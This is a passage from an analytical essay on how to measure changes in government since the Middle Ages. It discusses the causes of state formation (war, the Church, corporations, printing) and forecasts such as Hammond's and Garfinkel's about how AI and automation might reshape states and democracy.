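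Only one of the six measures, the share of people living in a democracy, is about governance, and it has no data for the Middle Ages. It comes from Polity IV, which scores countries from 1800 onwards. By those scores, 0.69 per cent of the world's people lived in democracies in 1800, and Muehlhauser entered zero for every earlier year. He thinks the trend would look much the same if somebody scored the earlier regimes, which is reasonable for a chart of the whole world, where a few city councils would barely change the total. But the chart treats Siena under the Nine, Siena under Cosimo de' Medici and France under Louis XIV as equally undemocratic, so it can't be used to measure how much medieval government differed from what came later.

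Muehlhauser also wanted long-run figures for happiness and trust, but researchers have only recently begun to survey them. He thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, and he tried to estimate it. A chart of when states abolished slavery put the main increase around the time of the industrial revolution. He then read that serfdom had almost entirely replaced slavery in France by about 1200, which suggested that the increase came in the Middle Ages. But slavery had continued and perhaps grown in the Islamic world during the same centuries, and many serfs were arguably not much freer than slaves, so the nineteenth century seemed right again. Whether freedom increased greatly in medieval Europe depends heavily on whether serfs count as free. Muehlhauser gave up without an estimate.

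### Morris's index of social development

Muehlhauser took his figures for energy and war from Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford. In *Social Development* (2010), Morris wanted to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world, and thought that scholars kept disagreeing because they had never settled what they were trying to explain. He defined social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. His index measures four traits, which are energy captured per person, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. The society with the highest value of a trait in the year 2000 gets 250 points for it, and every other society gets points in proportion, so the highest possible total for 2000 is 1,000 points. Morris weighted the traits equally because he saw no reason to assume that any other weighting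 would hold for 16,000 years.

Americans in 2000 used about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, counting food, fuel and raw materials, which scores the full 250 points for energy on Morris's index. Morris estimates that the leading region of the West used 38,000 kilocalories in 1800 and 27,000 in 1300, and the 1300 figure scores 29 points. Energy capture therefore rose about 8.5-fold between 1300 and 2000. The leading region was the Mediterranean basin in 1300 and the United States in 2000, so the index doesn't follow the history of any one country.

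None of the four traits is a form of government. Organisation comes closest, but Morris measures it by the size of the largest city, so a despotism and a republic whose largest cities are the same size get the same organisation score. He stresses that a high score doesn't imply moral worth. He also assumes the index contains errors, and asks critics to show that they are big enough to change the basic shape of the curve. That is a fair challenge for his question, which is mainly whether East or West was ahead and when, but comparing the sizes of two changes also requires the differences between scores to be accurate.

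### One dimension of social complexity

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, asked whether societies vary along a single scale. They used Seshat, a databank in which research assistants code information about past societies under the guidance of historians and archaeologists. They divided the world into ten regions and picked three areas in each, one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. For each area they recorded which polity, or independent political unit, was there at the turn of each century, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900. The resulting sample had 414 polities, from villages to empires. They coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government,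 infrastructure, writing, kinds of literature, and money.

They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the characteristics that varies most from one society to another. If the nine had nothing to do with each other, no combination would capture much more than a ninth of the variation. The best one captured 77.2 per cent, and all nine contributed about equally to it. This percentage mostly reflects how closely the characteristics go together. If every pair had the same correlation $r$, the first component would capture

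$$\frac{1+8r}{9}$$

of the variation, so 77 per cent corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.74. The actual correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.88.

To check that the pattern held across the world, the team left out one region at a time, fitted their models to the rest and predicted the missing region's characteristics. On their measure of accuracy, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America, 0.53 for Europe and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Population was the easiest characteristic to predict, at 0.84, and government and money were the hardest, at 0.53 each. So big societies with writing and coins tend to have professional officials and courts, but the other characteristics leave about half the variation in government unexplained.

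Critics argue that a second dimension would have mattered more if the data had covered the intensity of farming and the growth of towns. The team replied that they had already measured the size of the capital. They also had no usable evidence for 3,700 of 21,000 data points, so they filled the gaps with plausible values, repeated the analysis on many versions of the dataset, and report that the result held up. A different finding from the same databank, about belief in moralising gods, reversed when other researchers stopped treating missing values as signs of absence. In *Can’t keep up with the flood of gobbledygook*, the statistician Gelman (2017) thought the complexity analysis was worth trying but complained that the way prominent journals work encourages big claims.

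The wide range of the sample probably also strengthens the result. Almost any features that empires have and Neolithic villages lack will correlate strongly in a sample that includes both. The same features could correlate much more weakly over a narrower range, such as from the France of Philip IV to the France of Napoleon.

Seshat's scale also measures little of the kind of change Hadshar has in mind. The data stop at about the point where industrialisation began to change most places. The government variables record whether a society had full-time bureaucrats, judges and soldiers, but not who chose them. Siena's score would probably have gone up in 1557, when the city passed to a larger Tuscan state, although its citizens had just lost their republic. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a collapse doesn't show in the scores if a large neighbour takes over straight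 away.

### How the arithmetic changes the answer

Suppose we compare a country's government in 1300 with its government today on four features, using invented numbers. Tax as a share of national income has risen 15-fold, the share of disputes that go to public courts has risen 2.5-fold, and the number of levels of administration has risen 1.2-fold. The number of chambers in the assembly hasn't changed (1-fold). The overall change depends on how we average these figures and on whether we include tax.

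| | All four features | Without tax |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Geometric mean | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The arithmetic mean adds the figures and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root, $(15 \times 2.5 \times 1.2 \times 1)^{1/4} \approx 2.6$, so one very large figure has less influence. The harmonic mean inverts the average of the reciprocals, which reduces that influence further. Two people who agree on every fact about this country could say that its government has changed almost fivefold or by about a third, depending on which average they use and which features they include. Dropping a single feature matters about as much as the choice of average.

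The same thing happens with real figures. Morris reports that during the twentieth century city size quadrupled, war-making capacity grew fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold, while energy capture "merely doubled" (his own table makes it 2.5-fold). Using the table's figure for energy, the arithmetic mean of the four increases is 34 and the geometric mean is 14. Morris's index gives a much smaller increase because he sets the maximum of 250 points per trait at the level reached in 2000. A society with full marks in 2000 would have had 62.5 points for cities in 1900, 5 for war, about 3 for information and 100 for energy, so its total would have risen from 171 to 1,000, or 5.9-fold. This is the harmonic mean of the four increases, and it is low because the fastest-growing traits add almost nothing to the 1900 score. If Morris had given the traits equal points in 1900 instead, the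 same data would show a 34-fold rise.

The scale of a chart has a similar effect. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear scale and equal multiples on a logarithmic one, where 10 to 100 takes up as much room as 100 to 1,000. Morris told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that on a linear chart his index looks flat until about 1800 and then goes almost straight up. On a logarithmic chart, it rises for thousands of years.

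In the same interview, Morris projected recent trends forward and got about 5,000 points a century from now, up from about 900 today. He called this four times as much change as in the whole period since the ice age. That is correct in points, but in multiples the West's score rose roughly 200-fold from about 4 points in 14,000 BCE to 900 today, and would rise less than sixfold from 900 to 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, the next century would contain about a third as much change as the previous 16,000 years, which would still be extraordinary for a hundred years.

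The right scale depends on the feature being measured. Multiples suit things that grow by compounding, such as economic output. They suit voting rights badly, because a rise from 1 to 2 per cent of adults is a doubling, and so is a rise from 50 to 100 per cent, which gives the vote to half of all adults.

The industrial revolution hardly looks like a break when plotted on different axes. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), a short note from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, plots the size of the world economy against the time it takes to double, both on logarithmic scales. In what the note calls a "very crude analysis", the industrial revolution falls almost perfectly on the earlier trend, though the group says it has no considered view. If the pattern is real, growth had already been speeding up as the economy got bigger, which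 makes the change less surprising but no smaller. A writer who calls a coming change unprecedented could mean that it will be larger than past changes or that it will depart further from the trend.

### Whether Britain industrialised suddenly

Economic historians disagree about how sharp a break the Industrial Revolution was, even in Britain, where the evidence is comparatively good. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts later cut this to about 0.5 per cent. He and Knick Harley argued that the older figures gave too much weight to booming industries such as cotton and too little to the many trades that had hardly changed. In their view, a few industries were transformed while the economy as a whole accelerated gradually. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national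 averages do not show how radically life changed in particular regions and for particular groups of workers. Gregory Clark also defends an abrupt break, writing in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes that efficiency growth rose from close to zero to close to 1 per cent a year "in the blink of an eye", by the standards of human history.

Part of this dispute is about how rich medieval England was. If Clark is right that it had more farmland than Broadberry thinks, medieval people were probably richer, which leaves less growth for the centuries before 1800 and makes the later change more abrupt. Broadberry and his colleagues estimate that English income per head roughly doubled between the 1270s and 1700, so in their account industrialisation sped up growth that was already under way.

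Clark has also written that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. Morris thinks this is mistaken because it counts only food. People weaken if they eat much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day and become obese on much more than 3,000, so food intake can't rise very far. Consumption of fuel, housing, clothes and tools can rise much further, and by the estimates Morris uses, it went from about 2,000 kilocalories per person per day among hunter-gatherers to perhaps 25,000 in Roman Italy.

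Measurements of change also depend on the dates chosen. Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of progress, argues that steam and coal were part of broader and longer trends than the usual definition of the Industrial Revolution covers. A longer period makes the total change bigger and the change per decade smaller.

The gradualists seem right about the national growth rate in the early decades, but that rate seems to be a poor guide to what happened in a cotton town, as their critics argue. A transformation of government could be just as uneven. If tax offices changed completely in five years and courts hardly changed in fifty, an average over all institutions would show a mild, steady trend that didn't describe any of them.

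### The level of description

The amount of change depends partly on how finely we describe what is changing, so better data wouldn't settle every disagreement about it. For example, a country ruled by elected assemblies for two hundred years might have extended the vote from landowners to all adults, while parties started telling members how to vote, committees took over most of the work from open debate, and the assembly began to sit all year instead of for a few weeks. The system has survived intact if we describe it as "rule by elected assemblies", but if we list its procedures, all of them are new.

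Two observers can disagree indefinitely about how much a society has changed if each is free to choose how detailed a description to use. If government is described only as some people making binding decisions for others, it has barely changed since 1300, but a description detailed enough to include paperwork would count a ministry's redesign of a form as a change.

People can also agree on a prediction and disagree about how much change it describes. In 2070, a country might still elect its parliament, but software might draft every bill, negotiate the amendments and advise members on how to vote, with members nearly always following the advice. One commentator could call this parliamentary government with better tools, and another the end of parliamentary government.

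How detailed a description of a society should be depends on its purpose. Hadshar worries that rulers may stop needing anyone's cooperation. For that purpose, "elected assembly" is too general, because an assembly can keep meeting long after it has lost the power to refuse anything, and the layout of the ballot paper is too specific. A description between these two levels would cover questions such as whether voters can remove the people in charge and whether officials could refuse an order. If the answers change, the society has changed greatly for her purposes, even if every institution keeps its name.

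A fair comparison also requires describing the past and the future at the same level of detail. If a writer summarizes the past as a single step, "from city states to nation states", but lists fifty differences in life under advanced AI, the extra detail alone will make the future seem to hold more change.

### What a claim about size has to specify

To defend a claim that one change is larger than another, researchers have to specify the features they compared and the place and date at each end of each change. They should also state whether they measured amounts or multiples and, if they combined several features, give the weights and the method. They should report the result under a few other reasonable choices, because a conclusion that holds only for the arithmetic mean is probably a product of that averaging method. Often it would be better not to combine the features at all.

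Hadshar's phrase "probably more profound" leaves all of this open, but her argument suggests a more precise claim, perhaps that by 2075 the share of British adults whose cooperation the state needs to tax, judge and police the country will have changed by a larger factor than it did between 1300 and 2025. This version is better because it could turn out to be false, but it ignores most of what people want from a government, including good treatment. It would also be hard to check, because historians would first have to estimate how many people Edward I depended on and decide whether to count the bishops, the jurors and the men who worked for his sheriffs.

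## What turned medieval polities into modern states

To predict where government will go next, we need to know what caused it to change in the past and whether that cause could operate again, not just how far it has moved since 1300. Scholars have proposed several causes for the change from medieval lordships and communes to states, and which feature of AI matters most depends on which cause is right.

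### War and taxes

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the standard explanation, which he summed up as "war made the state and the state made war". Anna Grzymala-Busse outlines it in Broadstreet before arguing against it. The collapse of Charlemagne's empire in 888 left Europe divided among many small powers. Between about 1500 and 1700, rulers who wanted more territory fought increasingly expensive wars. They needed taxes to pay for the wars, officials to collect the taxes, and parliaments to agree to them. On this account, rulers who built these institutions kept what they conquered while others tended to lose their lands, so modern states could form without anyone intending to create them.

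China provides some independent support. Mokyr and Tabellini (2023), in *Social Organizations and Political Institutions*, describe how seven regional states there began taxing agriculture and conscripting farmers as they fought each other between 475 and 221 BC. The winner, Qin, extended its bureaucracy over the whole country. The Chinese state's capacity to tax and use force stayed high by European standards. Around AD 1000, the Song emperors had an army of perhaps a million and collected nearly a tenth of total output in taxes, several times the share taken by Edward I's great tax of 1290.

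But war in China produced an empire of appointed officials and no parliaments, so war seems to explain why governments become strong better than it explains whom they have to consult. One suggestion that Mokyr and Tabellini report is that China's main threat, from the nomads to its north, strengthened the central government against local powers, while European rulers faced enemies on several sides and the continent stayed divided.

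If Tilly is right, AI will change government mainly by changing what it takes to win a war. Someone applying his theory would look first at autonomous weapons and at whether armies still need many soldiers and taxpayers. Software that speeds up tax offices would matter much less, unless a military rival forced governments to adopt it.

### Copying the Church

Grzymala-Busse thinks Tilly's account focuses on the wrong period and the wrong rival. Besides the parliaments that flourished before Tilly's wars, she points to the Holy Roman Empire. It stayed fragmented until Germany and Italy unified in the nineteenth century, so early modern war did little to merge small states into large ones. In her account, an ambitious medieval king's biggest rival was the pope. Popes deliberately kept Europe divided by paying allies, excommunicating rulers and backing wars against the emperors, who threatened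 papal territory from both north and south.

She tested this by adding data on conflicts with the papacy to an existing dataset of wars between secular rulers. In the medieval period, conflict with the papacy was associated with fragmentation, but secular war was not. In the early modern period, when popes had lost most of their power, the pattern reversed. This fits her theory, but fragmentation could also have led to some of the conflict, because popes may have found it easier to interfere where authority was already divided.

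Her evidence for imitation is stronger. Royal chanceries, the offices that wrote a king's letters and orders, used the papal chancery's formulas and script. Two governments are unlikely to develop the same script independently, though they might each invent tax collection. Royal courts also divided their work as the pope's did, with separate offices for money, petitions and judgments. The Church also taught kings direct taxation through the Saladin Tithe of 1188, which came with methods for auditing and sharing the proceeds. That example also fits Tilly's account, since the tithe was meant to pay for a crusade.

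The Church lost power when kings copied its administrative methods. It had supported the universities that trained lawyers and administrators, and kings who could hire these men no longer depended on clergy. Applied to AI, this theory implies that new administrative tools matter more than new weapons, and that the organisations to watch are those that run these tools best, which at present are probably technology firms. A government that rents its administration from a supplier and never learns to do the work would differ from medieval kings, who eventually used their own people to carry out the methods they took from the Church.

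### Corporations and clans

China had war and bureaucracy long before Europe did, but it didn't develop representative government. Mokyr and Tabellini think this is partly because of how people organised themselves when the state was too weak to help them.

Between the sixth and eleventh centuries, the Western Church discouraged adoption, remarriage and marriage between cousins, and banned polygamy. This broke up large kin groups. Europeans who needed protection, insurance or schooling formed associations of unrelated people, such as monasteries, guilds, universities and self-governing towns. Mokyr and Tabellini call these associations "corporations". In China, where the emperors encouraged Confucian respect for ancestors, people got much the same services from clans, which were groups of families descended from one man.

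Relatives can rely on loyalty and the threat of ostracism, but strangers need written rules and an agreed way to make decisions. European corporations therefore developed formal law, majority voting and ways of delegating power, and kings and parliaments later adapted these. Towns also controlled territory, so a king who wanted their money had to bargain with them. Clans governed no territory of their own and helped imperial officials collect taxes.

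Mokyr and Tabellini draw on detailed studies of how Chinese clans operated. In lineage registries from Zhejiang province, near Shanghai, rank depended on generation and age, never on wealth. In seven northern villages around 1900, almost half of the local leaders owned less land than the village average. Under the Qing, China's last dynasty, clans and communities settled most civil disputes by mediation. In about 40 per cent of one sample of cases, a few preliminary comments from the magistrate were enough to produce a compromise.

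These details are convincing evidence that clans and corporations worked differently, but weaker evidence that this difference shaped the state. China's central bureaucracy took form under the Qin and Han dynasties, about a thousand years before clans spread among commoners. Mokyr and Tabellini accept this and claim only that clans and corporations amplified an existing difference. Their account also shares evidence with Grzymala-Busse's. They attribute to corporations the same rule of consent that she attributes to church lawyers, and the Church was itself the largest corporation.

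On this view, the effect of AI would depend on which groups it helps to cooperate. Easier contracting and monitoring could let strangers form new associations strong enough to bargain with a government. But software could also replace an association's members by doing their work, leaving the association with nobody to represent.

### What studies of printing have found

Writers on AI usually compare it to the printing press. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), for example, calls AI the biggest thing since movable type and credits the press with the Reformation and the scientific method. It advises regulating a technology's effects when the technology itself has spread too widely to control. As a precedent, it cites Pope Leo X's 1515 ban on publishing any book without the Church's approval. The commentary admits that the ban was ham-handed, but a bigger problem is that it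 didn't stop Luther's theses, which were published two years later.

The first press with movable type began operating in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 about one in nine European cities had one. To estimate printing's economic effect, Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared population growth in cities with and without an early press. He used population because hardly any figures for city incomes survive, and he controlled for size, location, universities and the security of property, among other things. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with a press grew by 0.19 log points more than similar cities without one. If two such cities were the same size in 1500, the one with the press would have been $e^{0.19} \approx 1.21$ times as large by 1600. The article's headline figure, that print cities grew 60 per cent faster, refers to growth rather than final size.

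Printers may have picked cities that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar found that the future print cities had no clear advantage in the century before 1500. He also used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, which is one that affects a city's growth only by affecting whether it got a press. The alloy for casting type was a trade secret, and the men who knew it spread out from Mainz looking for towns with customers and financiers. Distance from Mainz didn't predict growth before printing, but cities nearer to Mainz grew faster afterwards, which Dittmar attributes to their presses. This method gives a much larger effect of 0.58 log points, equivalent to a city nearly 80 per cent bigger, but the estimate is very imprecise. The standard error is 0.29, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 per cent to more than 200 per cent.

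The average hides a lot of variation. Ports with presses grew enormously, though the comparison includes only 16 of them, while Dittmar detected little or no gain in inland cities. He thinks ports benefited because printers sold arithmetic textbooks and bookkeeping manuals to merchants. In the same regression, being a political capital was associated with an extra 0.95 log points of growth, five times the figure for printing. Having a government in town seems to have done more for a city's growth than having a press.

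The Reformation bears more directly on governance than city growth does, and *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) tests whether cities with a press were more likely to join it. A city that turned Protestant usually took away the clergy's privileges and then confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth, so its conversion changed who held power there. Rubin counted only presses set up by 1500, so the Reformation, which began in 1517, can't have caused them. But towns full of literate, independent-minded people might have wanted both printing and Protestantism, so he controlled for universities, bishops, self-government and distance from the main reformers, and used distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press.

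| Year | Extra chance of being Protestant for a city with a press by 1500 |
|---|---|
| 1530 | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 43.6 percentage points |
| 1600 | 28.7 percentage points |

Rubin suggests that the effect faded because politics mattered more once the new religion had arrived, and because printing had spread. The published version, Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014), reports an effect of at least 29 points for 1600. Large estimates like this one come from the instrumental-variable analysis. In a simple comparison, cities with a press were less likely to be Protestant. Once Rubin accounted for city size and self-governing status, the relationship turned positive, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

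The mechanism is plausible. Luther's 30 publications sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, and reformers wrote short pamphlets that people could read aloud to illiterate neighbours. Competition among printers also seems to have mattered. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a column on research covering more than 190 cities and towns, reports that places with more printing firms before the Reformation later printed more Protestant material, even after accounting for the amount and subjects of their earlier printing.

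Zhao (2023), in the draft paper *Rethinking “Distance From”*, criticises the use of distance from Mainz as an instrument, which Dittmar and Rubin share. By 1480 more than 120 cities had presses, so Zhao sees no reason why distance from Mainz should still have limited access to the technology in 1500. She attributes the correlation to the fact that neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, which makes distance from almost any point appear to predict almost anything that varies across a map. Most of her tests concern a similar instrument, distance from Luther's town of Wittenberg. She took another economist's analysis of which German cities became Protestant and replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, and 24 of them gave statistically significant results. One of the 24 was Rome, where the method implied that being closer made a city more likely to become Protestant.

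Zhao also ran simulations in which an outcome depended only on distance from one point, but the researcher measured distance from a different, irrelevant one. The irrelevant distance was significant 94 per cent of the time. That rate is probably too high for real studies, because the basic simulation contains no random noise and no other variables. Dittmar had also tried replacing Mainz with five other cities, and only Mainz gave a significant result. Still, the criticism leaves his 80 per cent estimate less reliable than his 21 per cent estimate, which doesn't use the instrument. Rubin's result is more doubtful, because it needs the instrument to be convincing.

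### Hammond's comparison with AI

Samuel Hammond makes the most developed argument from the history of printing to AI's effects on government in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He expects the spread of powerful AI to be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press", which in his account caused civil wars and uprisings and eventually drove the consolidation of the nation state.

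Hammond's mechanism is transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, reaching an agreement and checking that the other side keeps it. Institutions exist partly to reduce these costs. For example, a city licenses taxis because a passenger at the kerb can't tell a good driver from a bad one. Ride-hailing apps gave passengers ratings and a record of the route, and in New York taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. Hammond expects AI to have a similar effect across government. AI-written lawsuits would overwhelm the courts, so businesses would move their disputes to private arbitration. AI tax advice would defeat auditors. Neighbourhoods would buy their own surveillance, cities would become companies, and the federal government would shrink to managing contracts with private suppliers.

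Hammond calls this future "techno-feudalist", but the private cities and associations he describes look more like Mokyr and Tabellini's corporations than like fiefs, since people join them by agreement and can leave. The important difference is that members usually had a say in running a medieval corporation, while the managers of a company town answer to its investors. Hammond is describing what would happen if the American government hardly changed, and he would prefer it to reform itself alongside AI.

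The argument from transaction costs is better than the argument from printing, and it doesn't depend on printing having affected politics. The taxi example shows that easy access to information can quickly undermine a regulator, but also that the regulator can adapt. New York's taxi commission licenses the app companies' drivers too, and in 2018 the city capped the number of their cars. Lower transaction costs also don't always favour private bodies. They make monitoring easier for governments as well, and Hammond himself expects some countries to become police states.

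Hammond's forecast also conflicts with his history, since he says that printing ended in stronger states but expects AI to leave the American state much weaker. He could reply that printing caused disorder for a century or more before rulers gained from it, and that AI may follow the same course. That would be consistent, but the comparison would then support only a prediction of upheaval, and his prediction about how it ends would rest entirely on his argument about transaction costs.

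### Whether printing had opposite effects in Europe and China

People who doubt that AI favours either governments or their opponents sometimes claim that printing weakened rulers in Europe and strengthened them in China. If this is true, it is strong evidence against predicting from a technology alone whether it will strengthen or weaken rulers.

The European half is partly right. The press seems to have helped move power from the pope to lay rulers, weakening some rulers by strengthening others. Printing helped Luther's supporters against the pope and the emperor, but many princes and city councils welcomed the reformers because the new religion justified their own position against the Church. In England, Henry VIII broke the established Church's power for political reasons. Grzymala-Busse adds that the Reformation survived because Europe was so divided that a friendly prince could protect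 it. Printing also began as a service to the Church, which was among the biggest early customers and ordered papal decrees and indulgences.

The Chinese half of the claim is plausible. The government printed the Confucian classics in the tenth century, and cheaper books let more men study for the examinations that selected officials. But China's central bureaucracy was already more than a thousand years old, so printing could have reinforced it but not created it. The historian Kai-wing Chow, however, has argued that commercial publishing in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries loosened the state's control over how people interpreted the classics. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of printing on Chinese government as Rubin tried to do for the Reformation, so the claim is unsupported. The finding about competing printers does suggest how such a contrast could arise, if many rival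 firms owned the presses in one place and the court controlled them in another.

### What one transition can identify

A comparison between European cities can't tell us what printing did to Europe as a whole. Suppose that a city's outcome $y_i$ depends on whether it has a press, $P_i$, and also on how far printing has spread across the continent, $\bar{P}$:

$$y_i = a + bP_i + c\bar{P} + \text{other causes}$$

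Dittmar and Rubin estimate $b$ by comparing cities where $P_i$ is 1 with cities where it is 0. The term $c\bar{P}$ is the same for every city at a given date, so it cancels out. If printing had helped every king in Europe circulate laws and train officials, the effect would have reached every city, and the comparison would not detect it. Hammond's claim that printing built the nation state is mostly about $c$, which this comparison cannot estimate.

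Estimating $c$ would take several continents that adopted printing under different conditions. Europe and China differed in terrain, where their enemies came from, how their ancient empires ended, the power of their churches and how families were organised. One or more of these five differences could explain why their governments diverged, which makes $2^5 - 1 = 31$ possible explanations without counting printing. Adding Japan, India and the Islamic world would rule out some of them but introduce new differences.

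The causes also affected one another. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, argue that towns with mechanical clocks were more likely to take up printing, which then helped the Reformation. Rubin warns that if the press encouraged Protestantism, studies that credit either one with Europe's later growth may be including some of the other's effect. Likewise, a historian who adds up the separate effects of clocks, presses, Protestantism and war on the growth of states will count some of the same change several times.

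The European evidence is therefore most informative about how a press affected towns where printers competed and a prince or council stood to gain from a break with Rome. The findings would apply to AI only if challengers to existing governments had similar access to the technology and similar protectors. That depends on who owns the AI systems and which governments would shelter the challengers, neither of which can be determined from the history of fifteenth-century printing.

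## Whether democracy is a historical exception that automation could end

Printing changed who could reach an audience, but rulers still needed soldiers, taxpayers and clerks. Full automation could remove that need, and Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that democracy might not survive the change. His essay is more explicit than most comparisons between past and future government because it names a date, gives a probability, and separates conclusions drawn from the long-run record from those drawn from theories about causes.

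### A trend two centuries old

Garfinkel calls a state a "proper democracy" if voters at least indirectly elect its most important figures, a large share of the people can vote, and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally. Nearly all states of the past five thousand years fail this test. A few small Greek states came close for a couple of centuries, but states with democratic elements tended to lose them as they grew or came under the influence of larger neighbours. Democracy became common only in the past two centuries, with a severe setback in the middle.

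Two hundred years isn't long for a social trend, and Garfinkel gives examples of trends that ended. Witch-hunting took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Other trends lasted much longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, and the spread of Christianity and Islam hasn't reversed.

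He asks how surprised we should be if democracy is no more common a thousand years from now than it was in the year 1000. His final forecast is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that the share of people living under proper democracy be substantially lower than today's, which he puts at 10 to 50 per cent depending on how strictly one defines it. A fall from 40 to 20 per cent would probably count, though the world would still be far more democratic than it was in the Middle Ages. The forecast also assumes that at least a million people exist and largely govern themselves, so extinction or rule by machines would not count for or against it.

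Garfinkel first put the probability of such a decline at 80 per cent, then lowered it to 65 per cent, which he called a "mostly made-up credence". He didn't expect the decline to come soon. In the discussion below the essay, he guessed there was a 70 per cent chance that the average country would have a higher democracy score in 2050 than in 2021.

### What to count

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups a new case with, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Garfinkel mainly uses the class of all states. If the first states appeared around 3200 BC, democracy was common in about two of the 52 centuries between then and 2000. Other reference classes give very different base rates.

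| Reference class | Share that was democratic or self-governing |
|---|---|
| Centuries since the first states | 2 of 52, or 4 per cent |
| Centuries since industry began to spread | 2 of 2, or 100 per cent |
| Sovereign states in 1914 | About 20 per cent |
| Sovereign states after the First World War | 42 per cent |
| Sovereign states in the early 2000s | About 60 per cent |
| Centuries since our species appeared, if foragers governed themselves | About 96 per cent |

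The figures for sovereign states come from Boix (2023), *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*. For 1914 he counts states with competitive elections and votes for all men, and women could vote on the same terms in only four of them. His figures show that "2 of 2" is generous, since most states were still undemocratic more than a century after industrialisation began. Among countries that have industrialised and become rich, a much larger share are democracies today, and the exceptions are mostly oil states.

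The last row starts about 300,000 years ago and depends on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's view that people lived in societies of equals until about 12,000 years ago. Other researchers dispute this because many peoples who did not farm lived in settled groups with ranks and large inequalities.

Even the right class wouldn't give the right answer if we treated each century as a separate draw, because governments persist. Suppose, as a simplification, that the world is always either mostly democratic or mostly not. Let $a$ be the chance per century that an undemocratic world becomes democratic, and $b$ the chance that a democratic one reverts. Starting from a democratic world, the chance that it is democratic $n$ centuries later is

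$$P_n = \frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{b}{a+b}(1-a-b)^n$$

We can estimate $a$ at about 1 in 50, since one such change happened in about fifty centuries. We can't estimate $b$ the same way, because the world has been mostly democratic only once and that period hasn't ended. But $b$ affects the answer far more. If $a$ is 2 per cent, the chance that the world is democratic in ten centuries is 83 per cent when $b$ is 2 per cent, 40 per cent when $b$ is 10 per cent, and 4 per cent when $b$ is 50 per cent. Garfinkel's 65 per cent chance of decline would correspond to a $b$ of about 11 or 12 per cent.

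Readers of the essay suggested estimating $b$ by listing many social trends that had lasted two centuries and counting how many survived a third. Garfinkel liked the idea but added that short-lived trends may be missing from the historical record, especially for older periods. A list for the late Roman Empire would include both the rise of Christianity and the worship of Sol Invictus, a sun god whose cult did not last nearly as long. Without such a list, no one can be more precise than to say that such trends "often" reverse.

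The count also depends on what we mean by democracy. If we included the council-based governments that Stasavage calls early democracy, the base rate would be well above 4 per cent. Garfinkel acknowledges this in a note, but he is asking about mass elections. The objection matters more if we care instead about whether rulers need anyone's agreement.

Stasavage argues that early democracy died out as societies grew, as people found it harder to move away, and as rulers acquired new ways of monitoring production. A ruler who can't tell how much grain a village grows has to bargain with the villagers over tax, while one with surveyors and clerks can set the tax without their agreement. AI would presumably make monitoring easier still. Stasavage is fairly optimistic about the United States and Western Europe, because he thinks democracy survives a strong bureaucracy if habits of consent were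 established first. The two parts of his theory point in opposite directions when applied to AI, because consent did come first in these countries, but their governments may soon be able to monitor people in ways that no earlier bureaucracy could.

Choosing between all states and industrial states as the reference class requires a view about causes. The only reason to narrow the class to industrial states is a belief that industry helps democracy. If it helps by making people rich, a fully automated society belongs in the industrial class, since it would probably be richer still. But if it helps because factories and armies need people, an automated society doesn't belong in that class and might have more in common with agrarian states, or with no past society at all.

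### Why industry may have made rulers concede

Garfinkel takes his main explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their theory, elites resist democracy because voters may take their property, and resist less when they fear voters less or revolts more. Industrialisation may have both reduced their fear of voters and increased their fear of revolts. Peasants could divide a great estate and keep farming it, but workers who divided a car factory would probably ruin it, and its owner could threaten to build the next one abroad. Employers also gained from taxes that paid for schools. Meanwhile, crowds could gather more easily in cities, mass armies gave ordinary men weapons, and unrest in one industry could halt others that depended on it.

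Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers gave people the vote, rather than offering concessions and keeping their power, because people have little reason to trust concessions promised during a crisis. A ruler can break such a promise once the crisis is over, and giving people the vote makes it harder to break.

Boix thinks the prospects for democracy depend on which workers are useful to the owners of machines. The first factories mainly needed unskilled workers. In American manufacturing the skilled share of the workforce fell from 39 per cent in 1850 to 23 per cent in 1910. In Britain labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845, and full democracy was impossible. Electricity and the assembly line then created demand for semi-skilled workers who could read instructions and repair equipment. The average annual wage in the American car industry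 rose from $594 in 1904 to over $1,600 in 1924. Boix argues that this broad, well-paid working class made universal suffrage tolerable to the rich. Information technology has since shifted demand towards highly skilled workers and made incomes more unequal.

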